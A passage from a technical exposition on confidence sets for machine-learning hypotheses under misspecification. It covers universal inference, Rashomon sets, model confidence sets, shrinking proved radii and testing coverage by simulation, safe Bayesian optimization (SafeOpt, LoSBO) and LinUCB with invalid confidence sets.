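Looking only once, after 10,000 tosses, does not solve the problem. The set then contains only 3/4 in 57% of samples, only 1/4 in 41%, and both in 2%. The remaining hypothesis typically has more than 10³⁰ times the likelihood of the other, which looks like overwhelming evidence, but both hypotheses are wrong because the coin is nearly fair. Only after about 680,000 tosses does 1/4 have the higher likelihood in fewer than 5% of samples. Park and colleagues let the coin become fairer as the sample grows, so that the failure persists at every large sample size. They prove this failure for the split method, which selects 1/4 as the rival in about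 half of all samples and then excludes 3/4 in about half of those.

A set based on sequential predictions can at least come out empty when no hypothesis in the class is true. Suppose the learner gives both hypotheses equal weight before every toss, as the framework of Kirschner and colleagues allows, and therefore always predicts heads with probability ½. After 100 tosses with 50 heads, these predictions have a log-probability of −69.3, while both hypotheses have −83.7. Both are lower by more than ln 20 = 3.00, so the set is empty. This happens whenever the number of heads is between 40 and 60, which is about 96% of the time. If the class contained the truth, an empty set would have a probability of at most 5%, so it is good evidence against the class. A learner who updated the weights by Bayes' rule would never get an empty set.

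Log loss can also define a poor target. Park and colleagues consider a coin that almost never lands heads and a class with the biases 0 and ½. If the probability of heads is one in a million, the best-in-class hypothesis under log loss is ½, because the bias 0 incurs an infinite loss when a head appears. But 1,000 tosses will all be tails 99.9% of the time, and the set will then exclude this formal target and contain only the bias 0, which most users would prefer.

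### Repairs and what they cover

Which repair works depends on what is wrong with the model.

| Repair | What may be false | What the set covers |
|---|---|---|
| Normal likelihood with a sub-Gaussian noise level | the shape of the noise | the true mean function |
| Convex class | the whole class | the best member under log loss |
| Tempered likelihood | nothing, unless one power works against every rival | the true hypothesis |
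| Robust universal inference, log loss | the whole class, if log-likelihood ratios are not too extreme | the best member under log loss |
| Robust universal inference, other distances | the whole class | some member nearly as close to the truth as the best |

If only the noise distribution is wrong, the normal likelihood may need no change. The proof for the ellipsoid covers any noise of sub-Gaussian level R, and Kirschner and colleagues extend this to likelihood mixing for any class in which some member has the correct mean. The argument does not apply when every mean function in the class is wrong.

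A *convex* class contains every mixture of its members. Let q* be the member with the lowest expected log loss and p any other member. The mixture (1 − λ)q* + λp is also in the class, so moving slightly from q* towards p cannot reduce the expected log loss. At λ = 0, this loss changes at the rate 1 − E[p(y)/q*(y)], where the expectation is over the real data. The rate cannot be negative, so the average factor E[p(y)/q*(y)] is at most 1. The likelihood-mixing sets of Kirschner and colleagues therefore cover q* with an unchanged threshold. For example, if the coin is fair and the class contains all biases from 0.6 to 0.9, q* is 0.6 and the average factor for 0.9 is 0.875.

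The proof fails for the class containing only 1/4 and 3/4 because that class lacks their mixture, 1/2. Convexity has to hold for the predicted probabilities, not for the parameters. Averaging the predictions of two logistic regressions does not generally give a logistic regression, and the same is true of neural networks of a fixed size.

*Tempering* raises every likelihood ratio to a power κ between 0 and 1, so that the data count for less. Statisticians have proposed it to make Bayesian updating more robust, but the coverage proofs of Kirschner and colleagues for tempered sets still assume realizability. In its simplest form, tempering divides ln(1/δ) by κ, so κ = ½ raises this term from 3.00 to 5.99. The near-fair coin needs a much smaller κ, because the average factor is now 0.501 × 3^(−κ) + 0.499 × 3^κ, which is at most 1 only if κ is 0.0036 or less. The term then grows to about 823,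 and excluding 1/4 takes about 375,000 tosses. The learner would also have to know a safe κ in advance, although it depends on the unknown truth. The strong central condition requires one fixed power to work against every rival, and Dey and Williams count it among the strong assumptions they want to avoid.

Park and colleagues instead keep the split likelihood ratio and change its threshold. They fit a rival on one half of the data and compute T = ln(likelihood under the rival / likelihood under h) for each of the n₀ observations in the other half. With s for the standard deviation of these values, the rule at δ = 0.05 is

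keep h if the average of T ≤ 1.645 s/√n₀.

This tests whether the rival has a higher expected log-likelihood than h, which doesn't require either to be true. The best hypothesis in the class has an expected log-likelihood at least as high as the rival's, so the test can exclude it only by chance.

The original threshold was ln(1/δ)/n₀, which shrinks much faster than the random error in an average. With 5,000 tosses in the second half and 1/4 as the rival, the original rule drops 3/4 when tails lead by more than 2, and the new rule drops it when they lead by more than 116. If the model is true, the extra caution enlarges the set only modestly. For normal observations with unit variance and a perfect rival, the new rule typically excludes means further than 3.3/√n₀ from the truth, compared with 2.4/√n₀ for the original rule.

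The new rule has approximate coverage in large samples. Park and colleagues bound the error when the log-likelihood ratios have slightly more than two finite moments. They also add a little artificial noise to each ratio so that s cannot shrink to zero when a hypothesis is almost identical to the rival. If the ratios are bounded, a version based on Hoeffding's inequality is valid at every sample size.

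For the coin with one head in a million, Park and colleagues recommend a different target, such as the hypothesis closest to the truth in total variation or Hellinger distance. These distances barely change when a tiny share of the probability moves, so bias 0 is the best choice. The guarantee is weaker. With probability at least 1 − δ, the set contains a hypothesis whose distance from the truth is at most ν times the smallest distance achieved in the class, for a fixed ν ≥ 1. That hypothesis may not be the best in the class, and its mean, for example, may be quite different.

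To reduce the excess width of split sets, *On the Precise Asymptotics of Universal Inference* (Takatsu, 2025) rescales the statistic by its estimated standard deviation and corrects its bias. In regular parametric models, the coverage then approaches 1 − δ, even under misspecification, if the product of two estimation errors is negligible.

Even with any of these repairs, the size of the set doesn't measure how good the model is. *Information Based Inference in Models with Set-Valued Predictions and Misspecification* (2024) makes this point for models that predict only a set of possible outcomes. Its confidence set for the best-fitting parameters is never empty, and the margin around those parameters depends on sampling noise, not on how wrong the model is.

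### Keeping every hypothesis with near-minimal risk

Someone who will judge a classifier by its error rate should aim for the hypothesis with the lowest error rate, not the one with the lowest log loss. Dey and Williams's confidence set covers the hypothesis with the lowest risk, whether the loss is error rate or any other. As in the noisy papaya label example, the set keeps every hypothesis whose empirical risk is within a tolerance ε of the lowest.

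The proof needs *uniform convergence* at ε/2: with probability at least 1 − δ, the empirical risk of every hypothesis in the class is within ε/2 of its risk. Write R for risk, R̂ for empirical risk, h₀ for the best-in-class hypothesis and ĥ for the one with the lowest empirical risk. Then

R̂(h₀) ≤ R(h₀) + ε/2 ≤ R(ĥ) + ε/2 ≤ R̂(ĥ) + ε.

The outer steps use uniform convergence, and the middle one holds because no hypothesis has lower risk than h₀. So h₀ stays in the set.

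The same event limits how bad the other members can be. For any h in the set,

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + ε/2 ≤ R̂(ĥ) + 3ε/2 ≤ R̂(h₀) + 3ε/2 ≤ R(h₀) + 2ε.

Every member therefore has a risk within 2ε of the best. Dey and Williams state that both results hold with probability at least 1 − 2δ, but both follow from the same event, so they hold together with probability at least 1 − δ.

For a finite class and the 0–1 loss, Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound give

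ε = 2 √( ln(2|H|/δ) / (2n) ).

With 1,000 classifiers and δ = 0.05, the results are as follows.

| Examples n | Tolerance ε, percentage points | Largest excess risk of a member (2ε) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 14.6 | 29.1 |
| 10,000 | 4.6 | 9.2 |
| 100,000 | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

These figures apply only if the 1,000 classifiers were fixed before anyone looked at the n examples. If a team trains 1,000 networks on the same examples, the relevant class is every network that the training could have produced. For networks with one hidden layer of ten units, Dey and Williams use a bound that depends on the size of the weights instead of the number of hypotheses. If the inputs and each hidden unit's weight vector have length at most 1, and the absolute values of the output weights sum to at most 5, their formula gives ε = 0.49 at n = 10,000 and 0.20 at n = 60,000. The loss is the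 absolute error, which lies between 0 and 1, and a network that always outputs ½ has a risk of 0.5 on yes-or-no labels, so the set excludes very little at n = 10,000.

Without uniform convergence, the set can include terrible hypotheses. Dey and Williams fit polynomials of unlimited degree to points near the curve y = 3x², with noise of at most 0.1. The fitted polynomial passes through every point, so its empirical risk is always zero. Its actual risk is about 13 with three points, about 78,000 with four and about 20 billion with fifteen, compared with 0.003 for the true curve. They conclude that no neighbourhood of fixed size around the fitted coefficients can keep covering the true ones. By contrast, a set defined by a tolerance of ε = 0.01 on the empirical risk always contains the true curve in this example, because the curve's squared errors never exceed 0.01. But that set also contains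 the polynomial with a risk of 20 billion, so its coverage is almost useless.

### Using the bootstrap to test regions of the class

Users often want to know whether the best hypothesis in the class lies in some region A, such as the networks with small output weights. Dey and Williams estimate the *plausibility* of A with the bootstrap, which imitates new samples by drawing from the existing data with replacement. For each resample, they compute the near-minimal-risk set and check whether it contains any hypothesis from A. The estimated plausibility is the share of resamples in which it does.

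If the best-in-class hypothesis lies in A, the plausibility reaches 1 − δ with probability at least 1 − δ in large samples, so a lower value is evidence against A. The proof requires A to contain every hypothesis whose risk is within some positive margin of the best, so the method generally cannot test a single hypothesis. The method also doesn't provide a value for ε, which still has to come from uniform convergence.

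The theory can require a very large sample. Dey and Williams simulate a coin that lands heads with probability 0.499 and test whether tails is the more common outcome. Their theorem requires 1,551,107 tosses, although the simulation reached 95% coverage with slightly more than a tenth as many.

Computation is another limit. To guarantee a 5% false-alarm rate, their formula requires about 3,050 resamples if half of the 5% is allotted to resampling error. Each resample requires finding the lowest empirical risk both within A and in the whole class, which for a network means training twice. With only 50 resamples, the guaranteed rate cannot be lower than about 24%. At that level, they tested a network that sorts handwritten digits into odd and even. The claim that the best limit on the output weights is 0.25 or less had a plausibility of 0.400, below the cut-off of 0.585, so they rejected it.

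### Rashomon sets and their tolerance

Machine-learning researchers usually call the set of near-optimal models a *Rashomon set*. The statistician Leo Breiman borrowed the name in 2001 from Akira Kurosawa's film about witnesses with conflicting accounts of one event. For some simple model classes, algorithms can list the models in such a set. Models in the same set often make conflicting predictions about the same case.

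In *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026) use the same rule as Dey and Williams, apart from an optional penalty for complexity. They describe the typical tolerance as a slight drop in accuracy, for example 1 to 3 percentage points. This tolerance reflects how much accuracy a user would give up and does not depend on the sample size or the number of candidate models, so it does not by itself give coverage. For 1,000 fixed classifiers, the Hoeffding argument shows that a tolerance of 3 points gives coverage once there are about 23,500 examples, and a tolerance of 1 point once there are about 212,000.

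With fewer examples, a tolerance of 1 point can fail badly. Suppose 1,000 classifiers all have true error rates very close to 20% and make their errors independently, and the sample has 10,000 examples. Each observed error rate has a standard deviation of 0.4 points, and the lowest observed rate will usually be about 1.3 points below that classifier's true rate. A tolerance of 1 point then excludes the best-in-class hypothesis about three times in four, while a tolerance of 3 points almost never does.

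Real classifiers make many of the same errors, and comparing two classifiers cancels the errors they share, which allows a smaller tolerance. If no two of the 1,000 classifiers disagree on more than 10% of inputs, Bernstein's inequality, which uses the variance of the differences, gives coverage at n = 10,000 with a tolerance of 1.4 points instead of 4.6. A tolerance in the customary range can therefore be valid, but whoever builds the set has to show this for the class they use.

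A Rashomon set without such an argument still consists of models that fit the observed data almost equally well, which is enough for some purposes. Hsu and colleagues propose that an institution whose deployed model comes under attack could switch to another member without retraining. This use doesn't require the set to contain the best-in-class hypothesis, but the replacement may be worse than its fit to the observed data suggests. With a tolerance of 1 percentage point and 10,000 examples, uniform convergence guarantees only that a member's error rate is within 5.6 points of the best. With unlimited data, the set approaches the *true* Rashomon set, which contains every hypothesis whose actual risk is within the tolerance, rather than shrinking to the best hypothesis.

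Cui and Yang (2026), in *Model Selection and Averaging*, treat this true Rashomon set as the target. They compare linear regressions that have normal errors and include different variables, and they set the tolerance as a percentage of the lowest risk. From the data they compute an inner set and an outer set. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true Rashomon set contains the inner set and lies within the outer set. This guarantee holds for all tolerances at once, so users may choose the tolerance after seeing the results.

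When the variables are uncorrelated, each included variable adds σ²/n to the risk, where σ² is the noise variance, and each omitted variable adds its squared coefficient. Cui and Yang compute simultaneous confidence intervals for the squared coefficients. The inner set contains the models that meet the tolerance for every combination of values in these intervals, and the outer set contains those that meet it for at least one.

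Suppose there are three variables and, in units of σ²/n, the first squared coefficient lies between 20 and 50 and the other two between 0 and 6. With a tolerance of 50%, the outer set contains all four models that include the first variable. The inner set is empty because including the other two variables adds unnecessary error if their coefficients are zero, and omitting them adds too much error if their coefficients are large. Cui and Yang note that intervals for weak coefficients need not shrink relative to σ²/n as the sample grows, so the gap between the two sets can remain wide.

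### Model confidence sets

Hansen, Lunde and Nason (2011) build a *model confidence set* by elimination. They start with a finite list of models and the losses of each on the same data, then test whether all the models could have the same expected loss. If the test rejects this, they remove the model with the worst relative performance and test the rest. They stop at the first test that does not reject, and the remaining models form the set.

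Repeated testing does not require a correction here. While an inferior model remains on the list, a rejection is correct, and in large samples the procedure removes an inferior model. A best model can be removed only when no inferior ones are left, and the probability of a false rejection at that point is at most δ. The guarantee is approximate and holds for one fixed evaluation sample.

Because the test uses differences in loss, it can detect much smaller differences between models than a comparison of separate error rates can. Suppose two classifiers disagree on 4% of 10,000 cases and have observed error rates of 20% and 21%. The difference of 1 point is five times its standard error of 0.2 points, so the test removes the worse one. The near-minimal-risk set with ε = 4.6 points keeps both. If the data contain little information, however, the test may never reject, and the whole list remains.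 A model's presence on the final list is then no evidence that it is as good as the others.

Li and Zhu (2026), in *Sequential Confidence Sets for Coverage-Constrained Conformal Model Selection*, build sets that remain valid however often the user checks them. The candidates are forecasting systems that predict a range for each outcome. The best system is the one with the narrowest ranges among those whose average probability of missing the outcome is at most a limit τ. Discarding systems that clearly miss too often and choosing the narrowest of the rest is unsafe, because a system that misses too often may remain only because there is too little evidence against it.

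Li and Zhu therefore compute a confidence sequence for each system's miss rate. A system is certified if its whole interval is at or below τ, and ruled out if its whole interval is above τ. The set contains every system that is not ruled out and whose ranges are no wider on average than those of the narrowest certified system. With probability at least 1 − δ, the set contains the best system at every time, even if conditions change. A system can return to the set after leaving it, because the best system may change over time.

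They also prove a limit on any such method. In their example, one system issues ranges of width ½ and misses with probability p, and the other issues ranges of width 1 and never misses. If p is exactly τ, the narrower system is the best, but a valid procedure has at most probability δ of ever reducing the set to that system alone. This is because the data would look almost the same if p were slightly above τ, when the wider system would be the right choice. For p just below τ, the number of observations needed to single out the narrower system grows at least in proportion to 1/(τ − p)². With τ = 10%, moving p from 9% to 9.9% multiplies this bound by 100.

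The difficulty comes from the limit on misses, not from a near tie in width, since one range is twice as wide as the other. Near ties in loss cause similar difficulty, as the 680,000 tosses for the near-fair coin show. Li and Zhu recommend building in a margin before the evaluation starts. For example, if a system is designed to miss 10% of outcomes and the user sets τ at 11%, the user will eventually have enough data to certify it, provided it performs as designed.

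## Scaling the radius and testing the coverage

Proved radii are usually larger than a particular application needs, so practitioners shrink them. Some multiply the formula by a constant below 1, and others replace it with a round number such as 2. The smaller set excludes more hypotheses, but the coverage proof no longer applies to it, so practitioners need another reason to believe that it contains the target.

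### Where the excess comes from

A coverage proof allows for many cases that may not occur. The union bound adds up the failure probabilities of rivals that tend to fail together. The noise level R must cover the noisiest outcomes the assumptions permit, even if the actual noise is much weaker. A guarantee for all sample sizes protects a learner who checks the set after every observation, but some learners check it only once.

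In the papaya example with five measurements and 1,000 observations, the ellipsoid's proved radius of 6.70 is about twice the textbook radius, which assumes that the inputs are fixed in advance and the data are examined only once. Halving the proved radius to 3.35 still gives about 95% coverage if both assumptions hold, the inputs are evenly spread, and the noise is normal with standard deviation 1.

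In *Empirical Bayes Regret Minimization* (2019), Hsu, Kveton and colleagues point out that shrinking an interval is equivalent to accepting a higher failure probability or assuming a lower noise level. They cite earlier teams that chose the scaling constant by hand, by cross-validation or on shorter runs.

For the papaya ellipsoid, halving the radius amounts to assuming a noise level of 0.41 instead of 1. Changing δ cannot shrink the radius that far, because even δ = 1, which guarantees no coverage, gives a radius of 6.15. Cutting the radius by more than 8% therefore leaves no proved coverage unless the noise is weaker than assumed.

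### Halving the radius for the coin

With 62 heads in 100 tosses, the likelihood set for the coin had a radius of ln 180 = 5.19 and contained the biases 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. Halving the radius to 2.60 removes 0.5, whose log-likelihood is 2.82 below the best. The radius in the proof is ln(9/δ), so a radius of 2.60 corresponds to δ = 9/√180 = 0.67, and the proved coverage falls from 95% to 33%.

The actual coverage at 100 tosses has hardly changed. The set now excludes a bias if the best-fitting bias has more than √180 = 13.4 times its likelihood. For a fair coin, this happens with 62 or more heads or with 38 or fewer, which has a probability of 2.1%. Coverage for a fair coin is therefore 97.9%, compared with 99.9% at the full radius. The same calculation works for the other biases.

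| True bias | Numbers of heads that exclude it | Coverage at 100 tosses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | up to 38, or at least 62 | 97.9% |
| 0.6 | up to 48, or at least 71 | 97.5% |
| 0.7 | up to 59, or at least 81 | 97.9% |
| 0.8 | up to 70, or at least 89 | 97.6% |
| 0.9 | up to 82 | 99.0% |

By symmetry, the biases below 0.5 have the same coverage as those above it, so the lowest coverage in the class is 97.5%.

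These figures hold only if the learner checks the set once, after 100 tosses. After five tosses, the halved radius excludes the fair coin if all five landed the same way, which happens 6.25% of the time, so the coverage is below 95%. If the tosses continue without limit and the learner checks the set after each one, the chance that the set excludes the fair coin at some point is at least 17%. The likelihood ratio of 0.6 to 0.5 exceeds 13.4 at some point with a probability of at least 1/(1.2 × 13.4), or 6.2%, because each head raises the ratio by 20%, so it can first pass 13.4 by at most that much. The same bound holds for the ratio of 0.4 to 0.5. Adding the probability that the first five tosses are identical, and subtracting the overlaps, gives 17%.

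Shrinking the radius lowers the proved coverage faster for larger hypothesis classes. Multiplying the radius ln(|Θ|/δ) by c changes the failure probability in the proof to |Θ| × (δ/|Θ|)^c. With 1,000 hypotheses and δ = 0.05, cutting the radius by 10% lowers the proved coverage from 95% to 87%, and halving it leaves no proved coverage.

A builder who will look only once, after exactly 100 tosses, can compute a radius instead of guessing a constant. There are only 101 possible numbers of heads and nine biases, so a computer can find a radius that gives every bias at least 95% coverage. With a radius of 2.05, the lowest coverage is 95.8%. This radius is smaller than the halved one, but the calculation proves its coverage for a single look after 100 tosses.

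### How to test the coverage

For most classes, exact enumeration is impossible, and the builder has to simulate.

1. Choose many hypotheses from all parts of the class, including extreme ones, and treat each in turn as the truth.
2. Simulate at least 1,000 data sets from each, with the planned sample size. If the learner chooses its own inputs, run the whole algorithm, because its choices affect the coverage.
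3. Build the set from each data set with the radius intended for use, and record whether it contains the truth. If the learner will check the set repeatedly, count a run as a failure if the truth is ever outside.
4. Report the lowest coverage found, with its sampling error. Simulate that hypothesis again with new random numbers.
5. Repeat the test with noise levels and norm bounds that differ from the assumed ones.

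An estimated coverage of 95% has a standard error of 0.7 percentage points with 1,000 data sets and 0.2 points with 10,000. If the set contains the truth in all 10,000 data sets, the failure probability is below about 0.03%, with 95% confidence. Step 4 needs new random numbers because the lowest of many estimates tends to be too low. If 100 hypotheses all have exactly 95% coverage, the lowest of their estimates from 1,000 data sets each will typically be about 93.3%.

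Average coverage is not an adequate substitute for the lowest coverage. In *Trustworthy scientific inference for inverse problems with generative models*, Carzon, Masserano and colleagues (2025) trained a model on an unrepresentative sample of stars to infer stars' properties from their spectra. For large regions of possible properties, the model's credible sets had almost no chance of containing the true values.

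To find such regions without thousands of simulations at every point, *Confidence Sets and Hypothesis Testing in a Likelihood-Free Inference Setting* (2020) simulates each data set from a different true parameter. It records whether the confidence set built from each data set contains the true parameter, then trains a classifier to predict this result from the parameter. The classifier's output estimates the coverage at every parameter value. *Amortized Simulation-Based Frequentist Inference for Tractable and Intractable Likelihoods* (2023) uses a check that needs less computation because it computes the coverage only near the estimated parameters. But if the estimate is far from the true parameters, this check examines the wrong region.

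Simulations can also set the radius, as the enumeration did for the coin. *Likelihood-Free Frequentist Inference* (2021) uses them to carry out Neyman's construction when the likelihood cannot be computed. Carzon and colleagues use labelled examples to learn a separate cut-off for each parameter value. In the star example, their adjusted sets reached the intended 90% coverage across the parameter space. The labelled examples can have a different mix of stars from the target population, but stars with the same properties must produce the same distribution of spectra in both. The guarantee also requires a large number of examples.

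### Wrong noise levels and norm bounds

Step 5 matters because a large radius also protects against mistakes in the assumptions. The next table gives the coverage of the papaya ellipsoid at 1,000 observations when the builder assumes a noise level of 1. The noise is normal, and the inputs are fixed in advance and evenly spread.

| Actual noise level | Coverage with radius 6.70 | Coverage with radius 3.35 |
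|---|---|---|
| 1 | almost 100% | 95% |
| 2 | 95% | 27% |
| 3 | 58% | 6% |

With the proved radius, the builder can underestimate the noise by a factor of two and still have 95% coverage in this setting. The halved radius looks just as good in a test with the correct noise level, but it doesn't leave this margin for underestimating the noise.

Looser assumptions make the set wider, by an amount that depends on the method. *Robust Uncertainty Bounds in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2021) compares bands for an unknown function under larger assumed limits on the noise and the function's norm. In an example with strong noise and measurements on a grid, doubling both limits widened the best band from 20 to 42 on average. A band from Gaussian-process regression widened from 1,090 to 2,690. Most of that increase came from doubling the norm limit, while the best band was more sensitive to the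 noise limit.

### What simulation cannot show

In *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021) report an experiment that can serve as a template for such tests. They generated 50 functions with known norms and simulated 10,000 data sets of 50 noisy measurements for each function. They then checked whether the proved band contained the whole function, and with the correct kernel it always did. The scale factor was between 4.2 and 5.0 for δ from 0.1 down to 0.0001, so a proved factor need not be much larger than the constants in common use.

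They then used a kernel for smoother functions than the true ones. Its length-scale, the distance over which function values stay similar, was 0.5 instead of 0.2. At δ = 0.1, 2 of the 50 functions were outside the band in more than 10% of data sets. At δ = 0.0001, 13 were outside it in more than the allowed 0.01%. The researchers prove that the guarantee still holds if the length-scale is below the true one. With their correction for a wrong kernel, the band contained every function in every repetition, but its average width was about 95, while the measurement noise had a standard deviation of 0.5.

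The failures appeared only with one way of generating the test functions. When Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe built the functions as random sums of kernel bumps, none failed more often than allowed, even with the wrong length-scale. This second test alone would have suggested that the wrong kernel did no harm. A simulation can prove that coverage fails by finding one hypothesis for which it does, but success on 50 functions is weak evidence about functions of a different shape.

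Yang, Thompson and Sklar (2022), in *Guarantees for Comprehensive Simulation Assessment of Statistical Methods*, simulate on a grid of parameter values and bound how much the error rate can change between grid points. For certain families of models, this turns simulations at finitely many points into a guarantee for a whole region. They used the method to calibrate a clinical-trial design with four unknown parameters, but a network with a million weights has far too many dimensions for such a grid.

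Even a guarantee for the whole region does not show that the true function lies in it. Real data can reveal some errors, for example if predictions on held-out data miss by more than the assumed noise allows. But safety decisions often depend on how the function behaves where nobody has taken a measurement, which the data cannot show.

### SafeOpt and its fixed factors

SafeOpt, an algorithm that Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, has to make such decisions. It searches for the input that maximizes an unknown function, but must never try an input whose value is below a safety threshold. The inputs might be settings for a robot's controller, where an unsafe setting can wreck the robot, or for a device that stimulates a patient's brain.

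The algorithm starts with at least one input that the user knows to be safe and a limit L on the slope of the function. After each measurement, it computes the Gaussian-process band with the scale factor β. It certifies a new input as safe if the lower edge of the band at some safe input, minus L times the distance between the two inputs, is at or above the threshold. It then measures the input with the widest band among the certified inputs that could have the highest value or could help to certify more inputs.

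The method depends on the lower edge of the band, and therefore on β. Fiedler and colleagues (2024) report that every implementation they know of replaced the proved factor with a heuristic, and they list published examples that used fixed factors of 2, 3 and 4. To test the factor 2, they generated 100 functions of norm 10 and 10,000 data sets for each, with 100 measurements per data set. On average, a function left the band somewhere in 2,727 of its 10,000 data sets. The standard deviation across functions was 3,882, so the factor worked well for some functions and very badly for others.

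The size of the norm explains much of this. The proved factor is the norm bound plus a term for noise, so for these functions it is always above 10, more than five times the factor in use. A builder can't determine the norm from the data, because it depends on the whole function.

A band that fails somewhere leads to an unsafe trial only if it makes an unsafe input look safe and the algorithm then selects that input. Fiedler and colleagues therefore also ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on each of 100 functions, with 20 trials per run. With the factor 2, an average of 3.95% of runs violated the safety limit, but on the worst function 28.62% did.

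They compared this with their own algorithm, LoSBO, and with SafeOpt using the proved factor computable from the observed inputs, at δ = 0.01. They measured performance as the amount by which the final choice exceeds the safety threshold, divided by the largest possible such amount.

| Version | Runs that never start | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
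| Fixed factor 2 | 1.9% | 3.95% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| Proved factor, norm bound 2.5 (too low) | 3.2% | 0.86% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| Proved factor, norm bound 10 (correct) | 30.4% | 0 | 0 | 82.5% |
| Proved factor, norm bound 20 (too high) | 68.3% | 0 | 0 | 76.7% |
| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0 | 0 | 90.9% |

With the correct norm bound, the proved factor prevented every violation, but in almost a third of runs the algorithm never started exploring. Doubling the bound for extra caution more than doubled that share. When the norm bound was set to a quarter of its true value, 13.4% of runs on the worst function were unsafe, although δ allowed only 1%. This was almost half the share with the fixed factor 2. The result does not contradict the coverage proof, which assumes a correct norm bound.

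### Replacing the norm bound

LoSBO, short for Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization, removes the norm from the safety rule. The user supplies the slope limit L and a limit E on the size of the measurement error. If a trial at x gives the measurement y, the true value there is at least y − E, and at distance r from x it is at least y − E − Lr. The algorithm may try any input for which this lower bound is at least the threshold. For example, with a threshold of 0, a measurement of 1, E = 0.1 and L = 3, every input within 0.3 of x is safe.

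This guarantee involves no probability and no Gaussian process. The band still determines which safe input to measure next, but a bad band can only slow the search. β therefore becomes a "proper tuning parameter", and Fiedler and colleagues set it to 2, the value that had caused violations in SafeOpt. LoSBO also outperformed SafeOpt run with the correct norm bound, but its experiments used a slope limit calculated from the true function with a 10% margin. A user who sets the slope limit L too low loses the guarantee, and there is no proof that the algorithm explores well. According to *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025), the advantage is that engineers can derive a slope limit, unlike a norm bound, from physics or detailed simulations.

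Other researchers have tried to estimate the norm from data. *PACSBO* (2024) trains a small neural network on simulated functions to predict the norm and adds a safety factor. In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025), Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues generate random functions that agree with the measurements up to noise, compute their norms and use one of the largest as the bound. According to their theorem, 64 such functions are enough for 99% confidence that the bound holds with a probability of at least 90%. The theorem assumes that the norm of the real function comes from the same distribution as the norms of the random ones. Coverage tests are also limited by the assumption that simulated functions represent the real one, which is hard to check with a single unknown function.

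Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, drop the requirement that no trial be unsafe. Their algorithm makes its safety estimates more cautious after unsafe trials and less cautious after safe ones. It keeps the share of unsafe trials below a chosen limit for any safety function, or does so with a chosen probability if the safety measurements are noisy. This may suit a drug search in which a few candidates with side effects are tolerable, but it does not suit a machine that a single unsafe trial can destroy.

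Researchers working on real machines still use the norm-based theory. In *Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control Systems via Additive Gaussian Processes*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tuned the six coupled settings of a motor's speed controller without violating its hard safety limit. They state that their guarantee depends on valid choices of the factor, the kernel and the bounds on norm and noise. This one success is weak evidence that those choices were valid, since SafeOpt with the factor 2 was also safe in most runs. Fiedler and colleagues conclude from the reported successes that SafeOpt with fixed factors is cautious in practice but does not enforce hard limits.

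### LinUCB without valid sets

In other problems, a set that usually excludes the truth does no lasting harm. In a *linear bandit*, a learner repeatedly chooses an action x from a fixed set and receives a reward of θ*·x plus noise, where θ* is an unknown weight vector. Its *regret* is here the total expected reward it loses compared with always choosing the best action. The standard algorithm LinUCB builds the ellipsoid for θ* and picks the action with the highest reward under any weight vector in it. This is the action that maximizes

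θ̂·x + α √(xᵀV⁻¹x),

with α equal to the proved radius β. The second term is a bonus for actions in directions that the learner has rarely tried. The usual regret proof requires the ellipsoid to contain θ*, because the reward that the learner expects is then never below the best achievable one.

Ben Yahmed, Abeille and colleagues (2026), in *Does LinUCB Need Valid Confidence Sets?*, prove that any fixed α above zero is enough if the boundary of the action set is curved everywhere, as on a ball or an ellipsoid. With high probability, the regret over T rounds in d dimensions is at most of order

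(M/m) × (α² + β²)/α × √(dT),

up to very slowly growing factors. M/m measures how uneven the curvature is and equals 1 for a ball. For a fixed α, the average regret per round tends to zero, even if the ellipsoid almost never contains θ*.

The proof relies on the curvature of the action set instead of valid coverage, which the usual proof requires. On a ball, the best action points in the same direction as the weight vector, so even a small bonus tilts the action towards directions that the learner has neglected. Ben Yahmed and colleagues prove that after t rounds, the information about the least explored direction has grown at least in proportion to √t. The estimation error therefore shrinks at least as fast as t^(−1/4). Near the best point of a curved boundary, the lost reward is proportional to the square of the error in direction, so it shrinks at least as fast as 1/√t. Adding this up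 over T rounds gives a regret of order √T.

On a polygon, a small tilt usually leaves the learner at the same corner. Ben Yahmed and colleagues give an example with corners (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, ½) and (0, −½), true weights (¼, 1) and noise with a standard deviation of 1/8. The best action is (0, ½), with an expected reward of ½, while (1, 0) gives ¼. The learner starts with one of the two long corners because its initial estimate is zero and the bonus is proportional to an action's length. It soon estimates a reward of about ¼ for (1, 0) but learns nothing about the second weight. With α = 3/16, the bonus for (0, ½) is less than 0.1, too small to make the learner try it. For any α up to 3/16, the learner has at least a 49% chance of never trying the best action, in which case it loses ¼ in expected reward every round.

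With the proved radius, the learner avoids this trap. For T = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, β is about 1.57 in this example, which gives (0, ½) a bonus of 0.78. The learner would typically try (0, ½) within about ten rounds.

Ben Yahmed and colleagues ran LinUCB on a ball in ten dimensions, with β = 20 and 16,300 rounds. They tested six values of α, from β/256 to 2β, with 48 runs for each. The regret grew roughly like √t for all six. It was lowest at α = β/4, about 40% below the regret at β, although the ellipsoid failed to contain θ* in about three quarters of the rounds. At β/16 and below, the ellipsoid failed to contain θ* in almost every round. The theoretical bound is smallest at α = β and about twice as large at β/4, so it is a poor guide to the best constant.

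Hsu, Kveton and colleagues found larger gains by tuning the constant on simulated problems. They drew problems from a known distribution and measured the average regret over 10,000 runs. LinUCB's average regret was 341.8 with the theoretical width and 49.1 with the best constant. Their search method needed only 200 simulated runs to find a constant with an average regret of 55.5. In a simpler problem with two actions and 200 rounds, the best constant for a related algorithm was about 0.3, which reduced the regret from 10.0 to 4.2. A constant with low average regret may still lock the learner into a bad action on some problems. The gains also depend on real problems coming from the distribution used for tuning.

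### When a smaller radius is acceptable

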